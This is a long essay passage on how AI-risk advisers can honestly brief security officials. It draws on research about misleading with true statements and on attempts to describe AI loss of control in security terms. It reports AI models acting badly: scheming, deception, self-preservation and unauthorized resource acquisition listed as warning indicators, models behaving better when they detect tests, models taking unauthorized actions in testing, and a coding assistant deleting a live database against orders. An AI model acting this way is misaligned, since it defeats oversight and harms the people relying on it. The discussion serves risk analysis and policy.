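A case adapted from the review shows why Saul thinks avoiding a lie may make little moral difference. Dave is in hospital and needs heart medicine. A nurse holds up a bottle and asks a colleague, Fred, whether Dave has had enough. Fred hates Dave and wants him to die. Only Fred knows that the medicine in that bottle has expired, so he replies, "Dave's had enough," privately meaning enough from that bottle. The reviewer thinks Fred has misled the nurse without lying. If Dave dies, Fred's private qualification doesn't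 seem to make what he did any better.

The best defence of the ordinary view in the review is the philosopher Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant. Adler argues that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, but someone who misleads is only partly responsible, because rational adults are responsible for the inferences they draw. Saul replies that a victim's contribution to a crime doesn't reduce the criminal's guilt. A mugger is as guilty for robbing someone who walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet as for robbing someone careful. The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because a person can be mugged without doing anything, while a listener has to draw the false conclusion to be misled.

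The reviewer's point has some merit when the listener reasons badly. Someone who hears that a weakness in encryption poses no immediate threat, and concludes that it poses no threat at all, has ignored the word "immediate". But 11% was the right answer given what the official in Briefing B could reasonably assume, and she could not have discovered what the adviser had kept back by thinking more carefully. Adler's argument therefore does very little to excuse this adviser.

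Saul suggests that people commonly prefer misleading to lying because they confuse judgments of acts with judgments of character. Someone who goes to great trouble to avoid a false sentence may seem more scrupulous than a casual liar, even when the harm is the same. Even if Saul is right, there is a practical reason to keep an especially firm rule against lying, though it doesn't make misleading acceptable. A misled official can still get a true answer by asking the right follow-up question, but once she suspects an adviser of lying, she can't use anything the adviser says.

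### Experiments on misleading with the truth

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested how people use and judge paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which someone passively leaves a false belief uncorrected.

Briefing B is an omission if the official remarks that biological weapons must be the main danger and the adviser doesn't correct this, and paltering if the adviser selects alarming facts about biology to make it look like the main danger. An adviser who forgot to mention loss of control hasn't tried to deceive anyone, although the official will be just as mistaken.

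The most useful experiment was a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyers were research assistants following a script, and all intended commercial development. When the seller asked about their plans, some told the truth and some lied. The rest paltered, for example by replying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Rogers and colleagues then asked the sellers what they thought the buyer intended and recorded the lowest price they would accept. Finally, they revealed the buyer's plans and asked the sellers to rate the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

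| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price accepted | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer worked almost as well as the lie, and the small differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The deceived sellers were at first as willing as the others to deal with the buyer again. Once they learned of the deception, their willingness fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had lied or misled them with a true answer.

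People who palter tend to judge their own honesty more kindly than their counterparts do. In an online version with 98 pairs of real participants, the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7 on average, while their sellers rated it 2.8. But buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their sellers did, at 6.1 against 4.6. Most of the gap might therefore reflect a general tendency to flatter oneself, and the evidence that paltering widened it was only borderline. The comparison is also less clear because a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

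A simpler experiment, in which 258 people imagined either selling or buying a used car, also found a gap. Sellers who kept quiet about engine trouble and talked about how well the car started in freezing weather rated their own ethics 3.4 out of 7, while buyers rated the sellers' ethics 2.5. The experiment had no honest sellers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap was due to paltering.

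Paltering also seems easier on the conscience than lying. In another imaginary car sale, Rogers and colleagues let 550 people choose between telling the truth, with a 30% chance of earning a dollar, and deceiving the buyer. Some could deceive only by lying, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them lied. Others could deceive only by paltering, which raised it to just 60%, yet 71% of them paltered.

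In a separate survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% for outright lies. This survey deserves more caution than the experiments. Other researchers have since accused one co-author, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of the other four co-authors say that Gino helped collect data for the survey but not for the pilot test or any of the six experiments. The fourth didn't know.

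A final experiment found that people judged their own paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question (2.7 out of 7) than when they volunteered it (3.4). All 255 participants played the seller, so the result doesn't show how buyers would judge it. Similarly, if an official asked, "What worries you most about AI?", most advisers would probably feel uneasy answering with accurate facts about viruses.

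These were mostly negotiations between strangers over small sums, and an adviser isn't trying to take the official's money. But people usually expect the other side in a negotiation to pursue its own interests. An official who expects an adviser to help her may be less watchful, and may resent the deception more. Even if the adviser feels he said nothing untrue, that feeling is a poor guide to how she would judge the briefing if she learned what it left out.

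### When candour misleads

Stephen John (2018) argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that insisting on these virtues can be dangerous. His argument challenges the conclusion suggested so far, that advisers should simply be more open.

He argues that non-experts can't check most scientific findings themselves, so they assume that scientific institutions put forward only claims that meet proper standards. But many people have an idealised picture of how scientists work. When they see actual scientific practice, they may mistakenly think something has gone wrong and reject a sound result.

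In 2009, somebody made public a large number of emails between climate scientists. Moore's reply to John, *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018), quotes one that mentions using a "trick" to "hide the decline". To outsiders this looked like fraud, but closer inspection showed none. True information had left many readers with a false belief. The case shows that more disclosure doesn't always leave people better informed, though it is an imperfect test of openness because nobody had selected or explained the emails to help the public understand them.

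Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describes how John applies this to particular virtues. John argues against requiring sincerity, since a scientist speaking for a panel may properly state its agreed view without sharing it, or keep quiet about a private belief that nobody has reviewed. He also argues against requiring honesty, since a full account of the uncertainties can paralyse policymakers or make the experts look incompetent. In his view, scientists may sometimes do better to give a falsely precise figure if it leads people to a belief that is true and well supported. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. He would keep a ban on "wishful speaking", putting forward poorly supported claims for some purpose other than informing people.

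Some evidence supports his worry about candour. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a pattern in which openness about good news raises trust in science and openness about bad news lowers it. An adviser who admits that 10% is a personal judgment, and that colleagues' figures range from below 1% to above 50%, is giving bad news about the field to the official. She may decide that nobody knows anything and move on. If the adviser said only "about one in ten", her belief might end up closer to what the adviser thinks the evidence supports.

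That is a plausible excuse for simplifying Briefing A. It doesn't excuse Briefing B, because John allows experts to be less candid only to bring listeners to well-supported beliefs. Briefing B misleads the official into believing that biological attack is probably the greater danger, which the adviser thinks is wrong.

The adviser left out loss of control because the official would find it far-fetched, not because the evidence was too weak. The best excuse for the omission is John's point about private beliefs, that perhaps an expert shouldn't assert the 10% figure because nobody has established it to scientific standards. This excuse is strongest for a government evaluator whose institute has published no estimate. But the 2% figure for biological attack also rests on judgment, and the adviser was happy to give that one. An adviser who doubted the evidence could say, "My institute has no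 agreed estimate for loss of control, so I'm leaving it out," and the official would not take the omission as reassurance.

The official also differs from the audience John's argument depends on, which has an unrealistic picture of expert work. A senior security official reads uncertain assessments every day and knows that analysts disagree and that forecasts involve judgment. She may know little about AI, but she is unlikely to be shocked that estimates of its risks are uncertain.

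Moore's main objection is that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it. No adviser could say, "I'm giving you a falsely precise number because you'd mishandle the real one," and expect it to work. He compares the attitude behind it to that of American doctors in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. An adviser who is sure that an official would stop listening at the words "loss of control" could be just as mistaken.

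Moore adds that people rarely judge experts by themselves. They rely on others they trust, such as journalists, campaign groups or parliamentary committees, to do it for them. Figdor similarly points out that audiences choose among competing sources. A security official has a staff and hears from many advisers, and any of them might tell her what one adviser left out. She would then have to wonder what else was missing, even from the parts of that adviser's briefing that were complete.

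An adviser can argue from the official's own premises without hiding anything. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture in his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. The speaker starts from what they believe are the other person's convictions and tries to show that these support a conclusion the other person had resisted. For example, a secular citizen might argue that a neighbour's religion gives good grounds for tolerating other faiths. Rawls required the speaker to be sincere, to be open about what they are doing, and to say that they don't assert the premises themselves. An adviser could tell the official, "You're mainly worried that a foreign service will steal one of these models. That isn't my main worry, but if it's yours, you should want much tighter security at the laboratories." The official gets an argument she can use, and if she asks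 about the adviser's own main worry, the adviser has to tell her.

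## Describing loss of control of AI in security terms

An adviser who argues from the official's premises still has to explain their own main worry, loss of control of AI, at some point. The official will probably understand it faster in the security terms she uses at work. But those terms come from dealing with enemies, and they can unintentionally make loss of control sound like a different danger.

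Four questions help to check whether a translation has kept the danger the same:

- Is the cause still a system acting on its own, or has it become an enemy using the system?
- Are the size and permanence of the harm the same?
- Does the listener learn how likely the danger is?
- Does the listener learn how uncertain that estimate is?

An adviser can state how likely a risk is without conveying how uncertain the estimate is, for example by saying "10%" as though somebody had measured it.

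Three groups have published detailed attempts to describe loss of control in terms that security officials know.

### Watching for warning signs

During the Cold War, American intelligence officers listed things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and watched for them. This method is called indications and warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply it to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the White House National Security Council staff. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that officials already know the method and can use it to ask good questions without mastering the technical details.

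The method assumes an adversary. The US military defines an indicator as information that reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary" to take some course of action. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote this definition and then write their own, in which an indicator is a behaviour of an AI system that could signal progress towards loss of control. Kelly adds in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that the danger "isn't about one country gaining advantage over another". Officials who notice the new definition can therefore still see that the danger comes from the AI system itself. An adviser who only tells an official "we're tracking the indicators" can't count on the official understanding this.

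There are seven indicators. For some of them the report names signs to look for, and for others its examples suggest a test.

| Indicator | What the system does | How someone could watch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues other aims while seeming obedient | Look for gaps or invented steps in its written reasoning |
| Manipulation | Picks out and exploits people who are easy to influence | Compare how it treats vulnerable users and others |
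| Deception | Gives people false beliefs | Compare its answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown or correction | Try to shut it down in the middle of a task |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, money or help that nobody approved | Look for odd network connections and permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a wrong goal it learned in training | Try it in unfamiliar settings |
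| Drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour | Look for unrecorded changes to the model |

Goal misgeneralization is useful in a briefing because it's hard to mistake for an enemy's work. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a simple video game, always putting the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the system ignored it and kept going right, which it had learned to do without anyone intending it.

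Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels. At Level 0 nobody has seen any of the indicators. At Level 1 they have appeared only in research, at Level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 in a consistent pattern across different uses. At Level 4 there are widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 controls have failed, and there is large-scale harm "with limited containment options". That phrase could describe a terrible year or the permanent end of human control, so the scale only partly conveys the size of the danger. The report also sets aside artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, from which many researchers expect the worst outcomes.

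The likelihood is easier to get wrong. The report says that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The 5% is a threshold for action, but a busy official could easily remember it as an estimate. The levels don't give a likelihood either, since they record what people have already seen. But the scale was based partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels, which do express how likely an attack is. An official used to that system may hear "Level 2 out of 5" and conclude that a catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

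The Institute for Security and Technology has since applied its scale to real events. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examined recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions against real systems during testing. It rated them Level 2 and noted that the models seemed intent on finishing their tasks, with no sign of a broader goal. This caveat gives the apparent cause and makes clear that it is uncertain. The Level 2 rating is less well supported, because one case combined deception, manipulation and unauthorized resource acquisition. The original scale lists three indicators in a single case among the signs of Level 4, but doesn't make clear whether one such sign is enough for that rating.

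A deeper difficulty is that warning methods assume visible precursors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves describe research in which models recognized that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that experts see a 20% chance that a new model has hidden aims, and that a model without any always passes the tests. If the tests catch hidden aims 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to

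(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2%

But if the model often recognizes a test, and the tests therefore catch hidden aims only 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to just

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 17%

One of the easier points to translate is that an AI system may detect when someone is watching it. Intelligence officers already know about armies that hide their tanks when a satellite passes over, so an adviser can use that comparison.

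### Measuring it like a hurricane

Another approach is to sort cases by how much damage they do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, complain that policymakers have no definition they can act on. Their *Loss of Control Playbook* proposes three categories based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

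Stix and colleagues based their boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control on the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the greatest threats to the country. That assessment counted an earthquake, flood or hurricane as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They call anything below that a deviation, which people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control exceeds the threshold and does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and their main example is human extinction.

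They arrived at these categories after reading 130 works on AI, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to price. Eight of those fall in the bounded category and four in the strict one. These are five of the twelve:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Category |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to other computers and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | Bounded |
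| An email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| "CyberChain Reaction": a security system locks out its own administrators | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a pandemic that kills at least a quarter of humanity | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI system causes human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

CyberChain Reaction would work well in a briefing. In it, American organizations adopt an AI system to protect their networks, and it works so well that they deploy it everywhere. In pursuit of perfect security, the system starts to treat human delays as a risk, and then attempts to shut it down as threats. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. Any security official has planned for these consequences, but here there is no attacker. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues asked what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria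 would have cost if they had struck the whole United States with the same force, and got a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. An adviser who quotes only the midpoint leaves out most of that uncertainty.

But money is a poor measure of permanence. The figure for extinction is the average of two others, one of which is the world's total wealth, which values people at exactly what they own. By these estimates, extinction is about four and a half times as bad as the pandemic, even though people could recover from the pandemic. Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a severe but brief disaster or a mild but permanent one. They acknowledge this and suggest further research on it. They also leave out outcomes in which people survive but never again decide their own future, because these are so hard to price. This is a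 serious omission for an adviser whose 10% includes such outcomes.

They explain the cause better. They argue that loss of control is set off by a malfunction, either misalignment or an ordinary failure such as a software error, and doesn't require an enemy. The word "malfunction" may still mislead an official, since people usually switch off a broken machine and repair it. A misaligned system could pursue the wrong goal extremely well, and could resist being switched off.

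Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any scenario is, but they argue that society will almost certainly face loss of control eventually. They think economic pressure will lead people to give capable systems more access, and that nobody can guarantee such a system will never malfunction. "Eventually" isn't much help to someone preparing a budget. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, loss of control would be nearly certain over ten thousand years but have about a 1% chance of happening in the next ten.

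The two groups also classify the same event differently. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this as evidence that several of their indicators have already appeared. Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation, which they don't count as loss of control, partly because they worry about raising false alarms. Both positions are reasonable, since a small incident can be a warning of a larger one. But an official who heard from both groups might think they disagreed about whether anyone had lost control of an AI system yet.

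### Treating it as a problem of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest of the three translations. It lists loss of control beside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security, and describes three ways it could happen. Companies and armed forces could come to depend on AI so heavily that people no longer really decide anything. Someone could deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. Or AI systems could take over AI research entirely, each generation designing the next, until they advanced faster than the measures meant to keep them safe. The paper calls this last process an intelligence recursion.

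Hendrycks and colleagues model their main proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on nuclear deterrence. If one state started a reckless project to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that the state might lose control of the result, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already more or less in this position.

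The proposal has an advantage for an adviser because a government that believes its rivals will wreck the project will be deterred from risking loss of control, even if it doesn't believe in that risk.

For the same reason, an official can accept the whole plan without understanding the adviser's worry. The adviser fears an AI system that nobody controls, but the official may support sabotage purely because she fears that China might control such a system and become dominant. If her own country found a way to protect its project from sabotage and stay ahead, she would be relieved and might want the project to speed up, while the adviser would be at least as worried as before.

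Deterrence also requires rational actors, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. It can influence the people who decide whether to begin an intelligence recursion, but a government that has already lost control of a system can't obey a demand to stop it. Deterrence also does little about a slow slide into dependence on AI, because there is no single project to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues use deterrence only for the recursion and rely on other measures, such as keeping advanced chips away from terrorists, for the other two routes, so an official who remembers only MAIM has missed those two.

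*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises further problems with the proposal itself. Deterrence could escalate into war, and it would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good. If AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, states would be left with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Still, this description is the most faithful of the three to the risk's size and permanence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people might get only one chance and could all die. They also offer a comparison from the official's own field. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The adviser's 10% is more than 30,000 times that.

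Their statement about likelihood is conditional, and an adviser should repeat the condition with it. They write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start an intelligence recursion at full throttle. If "highly likely" means 80%, and there is a one in eight chance that anyone starts such a recursion in the next ten years, the overall chance from this route is 10%. An official who misses the "if" will think the authors put it at 80%. The adviser should also mention that the authors call loss of control the least understood of their three threats.

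None of the three groups gives an overall probability of catastrophe. An adviser who borrows their language has to supply one.

### Does it matter to officials whether everyone dies?

In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, a commenter who talks to policymakers in Washington doubted that they care much about the exact size of the catastrophe. Researchers see an enormous difference between an event that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody, because civilization could recover from the first. The commenter thought most policymakers don't, and that they take even "causes a national security crisis" and "kills literally everyone" in much the same way, as signs that the matter is very serious.

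On this view, officials need an explanation of the cause. They could easily take "AI causes a national security emergency" to mean a war with China. "Kills literally everyone" rules out some misreadings but doesn't explain how a system could come to act against the people who built it. The commenter tentatively advised saying "national security emergency" or "overthrows the US government" and then explaining the cause.

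This is one person's impression. It plausibly describes how to get an official's attention, but it is less convincing as a guide to what she should do next. If she pictures an emergency that the country can recover from, she might sensibly split her budget evenly between prevention and emergency response. If nobody can recover from the event, most of the response money is wasted. So an adviser might get away with "emergency" in the first minute, but should mention permanence before the official chooses between programmes. "Overthrows the US government" comes closer to conveying permanence, though many officials would think first of a coup and ask who was behind it.

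The commenter's point about the cause is stronger. An official who slightly misjudges the size of the risk may spend too little on the right problem, but one who mistakes its cause may spend a great deal guarding against an enemy's AI and nothing guarding against her own country's. That mistake can have serious consequences because of what governments do once they accept something as a security threat.

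### Two wordings of Briefing A

Briefing A, as first described, does only moderately well on the four questions. The adviser gives the likelihood as about 10% but doesn't say how much experts disagree. The word "catastrophic" is vague about the size of the harm and leaves out its permanence. The official could also still imagine an enemy behind the system.

It would be easy to make it worse using phrases like those in the three publications:

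> "Our adversaries are racing to build AI that can escape human control. A system like that could shut down hospitals and ports across the country. The warning indicators are already at Level 2, and leading experts say loss of control is highly likely."

An adviser could defend each sentence if challenged, but the briefing fails on all four questions. The first sentence attributes the danger to an enemy. The second describes damage that people could repair. The third treats a record of past incidents as a measure of future risk, and repeats "highly likely" without the "if" that began the original sentence. The briefing also gives no indication that any expert disagrees.

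This version passes:

> "Within ten years, a company here or abroad could build an AI system that works against the people running it, though nobody told it to and no foreign government is behind it. It might behave well in our tests, so we could get very little warning. We might never get control back, and in the worst case everyone would die. I think there's about a 10% chance of a catastrophe like this, but that's my judgment and nobody can measure it. Some of my colleagues would say less than 1% and others more than 50%."

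It takes less than a minute to say. If the adviser also leaves a written summary, it should give the number beside any standard term, such as Directive 203's "very unlikely".

The passing version sounds less like an intelligence briefing than the failing one, and someone might object that it has hardly any security language left. But it still covers things an official would ask about, such as who is responsible and how much warning there would be. If the official wants something closer to her own experience, the adviser can compare the system to an insider threat, a trusted employee who secretly works against the organization. She already knows that such people can pass background checks and do the most damage where they have the most access. The adviser should also mention the limits of the comparison. A foreign service may have recruited the employee, whereas nobody need have recruited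 the AI system. The system might also be able to make thousands of copies of itself, which an employee can't do.

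## What governments do with a danger treated as a security threat

An official who mistakes loss of control for an enemy's plot will probably respond with the tools her agency uses against enemies. Suppose a hospital engineer warns that "something could take out the generator", meaning a worn fuel pump, and the finance director puts up a fence and hires a guard. The director chose the fence, but the engineer knew how the director thinks about threats and could have mentioned that a fence wouldn't fix the pump.

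Whether an adviser is responsible for the remedy that a frame encourages depends largely on how predictable that remedy is. Nisbet's conditions mostly concern what the adviser says, and Pielke leaves the choice of remedy to the official. Soares comes closer to blaming the adviser, since he thinks people who hear about the wrong problem end up supporting or opposing the wrong rules.

### From a warning to emergency measures

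The best-known account of how governments come to treat something as a security threat is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They called the process securitisation. It starts when someone with influence presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it, and the speaker then gains support for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

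Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successful securitisation shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not whether the threat is real. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, an astronomer who convinced governments of the danger would have been right to securitise it.

On this theory, calling something a security threat is an act as well as a description, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise. The adviser is therefore partly responsible for what follows, but shares that responsibility with the official, because the audience has to accept the claim. The official may then give a minister a shorter version of the warning that omits the adviser's remark that the danger could arise without a foreign government's involvement.

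Not all security talk leads to emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme that separates threats from risks and both from ordinary politics:

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What speakers describe** | Direct harm to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem people can manage |
| **What it justifies** | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |

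One study counted how often various themes appeared in 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.7% of the coded passages concerned military uses and 3.3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times.

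Such counts show which words a writer uses, not what readers did in response. Still, they suggest that an adviser who raises loss of control with a defence body should expect its staff to look for an adversary.

### Deudney's objection

In the late 1980s several environmentalists, including Lester Brown and Jessica Tuchman Mathews, proposed redefining national security to include environmental threats, and Senator Al Gore called for a "strategic environment initiative". The political scientist Daniel Deudney replied in 1990 that environmental harm was a poor fit for the institutions that deal with war.

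Deudney pointed out that armies prepare for intentional violence, usually from abroad, whereas pollution is mostly an unintended result of ordinary activities, many of them at home. Military organisations are secretive and centralised, while protecting the environment means changing what millions of people do every day. He also worried that appeals to national security would encourage people to think in terms of "us" and "them" when the problem required countries to cooperate. And he thought the main factual link between the environment and security was weak, because he doubted that environmental damage would often lead to wars between states.

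*A Greening of National Security?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarizes an argument by Marc Levy. He accepted that ozone depletion and catastrophic global warming might threaten American security, but he doubted that calling them security threats helped, because the label changed neither the analysis nor the remedy. It might even draw attention to the cost of acting. He thought the American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s may have worked so well partly because people saw the problem as a health and chemical hazard.

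Loss of control resembles pollution in two of the ways that mattered to Deudney. Nobody has to intend it, and it could begin in the official's own country. But a handful of companies build the most capable models, using expensive chips in large data centres, so a central authority could do much more about AI than about car exhausts. Some secrecy would also help, because laboratories have to protect their models from theft. Deudney's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an intelligence agency should handle loss of control alone, but less reason to exclude the agency entirely.

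### "Threat multiplier"

Deudney did not persuade the US government. The Clinton administration set up several offices for the subject, including one for "environmental security" at the Pentagon, according to a Wilson Center report from the period. Sherri Goodman, who had held the Pentagon post, later directed the best-known attempt to explain climate change to the military.

In September 2006 CNA, a research organisation that works for the US armed forces, convened a board of eleven retired generals and admirals. They took briefings from scientists, officials and industry, according to *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (Gaffney, 2007), a talk by one of the members. In its April 2007 report, the board called climate change a serious threat to national security and said that it "can act as a threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions.

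The phrase kept much of the science. It named no enemy, and the word "can" allowed for uncertainty. Because a multiplier acts on something already there, an officer could gather that drought makes a fragile country more fragile but doesn't start wars by itself.

But the phrase also suggested a remedy that officers already knew how to provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 10% chance of civil war in the next decade and that warming multiplies this by 1.5, to 15%. Preventing the warming would bring the chance back to 10%. An aid and peacekeeping programme that halved the underlying 10% would bring the chance down to 7.5% even with the warming, and a defence ministry could start the programme next year. An official who cared only about preventing the war would choose the programme, and the emissions would continue.

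In the CNA report, the generals and admirals urged the country to start reducing the severity of climate change soon, because the risks would almost certainly grow with delay. Congress acted on the part that concerned the armed forces. A defence law passed in January 2008 required military planners to take climate change into account, and auditors later examined how well the Pentagon was adapting its bases. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Given the recession and the lobbying against the bill, its failure can't be blamed on a two-word phrase. But the case shows that officials can accept a faithful description of a danger and then act mainly on the part that falls within their job.

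In 2014 the board used stronger wording, describing climate change as a "catalyst for conflict". Mogelgaard (2014), in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth*, took this to mean a more direct and immediate risk. An adviser who makes such a change should give the listener new evidence about causation, because "multiplier" and "catalyst" suggest different causal roles.

### Britain changes a name

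On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its concerns, and announced a new team to work on criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

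All the examples in the announcement involve a human wrongdoer. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that people use "safety" for things that can go wrong by themselves, such as aeroplanes, and "security" for things that somebody might attack. It argued that concentrating on misuse was like ignoring the safety of a plane and worrying only about the pilot.

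Ten days after the announcement, though, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. The institute kept studying such risks under its new name, and that July it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. A civil servant who read only the press release might have concluded that the institute had stopped studying these risks.

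### The United States takes control of releases

The American government went further in 2026, when officials drafted an executive order in response to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, President Trump invited company leaders to watch him sign it, but he called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had telephoned him that morning to object. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

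Trump signed a slightly milder version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order describes this access as voluntary and states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement.

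The order doesn't mention loss of control. Its test is hacking skill, so it would cover an obedient model that is excellent at hacking but not a deceptive one that is mediocre at it. The test is still relevant to the adviser's fear, because hacking would help a system trying to escape, but it doesn't show whether a model would obey.

Ten days later the government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

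Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

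Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Researchers use the word differently, so a model could be aligned in Lutnick's sense but not in theirs, or the reverse.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Officials reportedly completed the rules for the voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the rules covered or who was allowed to read them.

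### How much of this did advisers cause?

There is little evidence that AI safety advisers brought about secrecy and export controls by saying "national security". The order followed a real leap in hacking ability, and the controls followed a specific report from Amazon. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became involved because small banks feared cyberattacks. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had separately asked for compulsory testing. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether safety was the motive at all.

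People who wanted AI safety measures had some influence. Anthropic says it spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called it a fairly major win for the administration's "safety contingent", but condemned the decision to classify the details. Neither fact shows that anyone recast loss of control as a cyber threat, or that doing so changed what officials did.

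An adviser therefore can't fairly be blamed for the events of June 2026. But anyone who briefs an official after them has a much better idea of what describing a risk as a security threat may lead to.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

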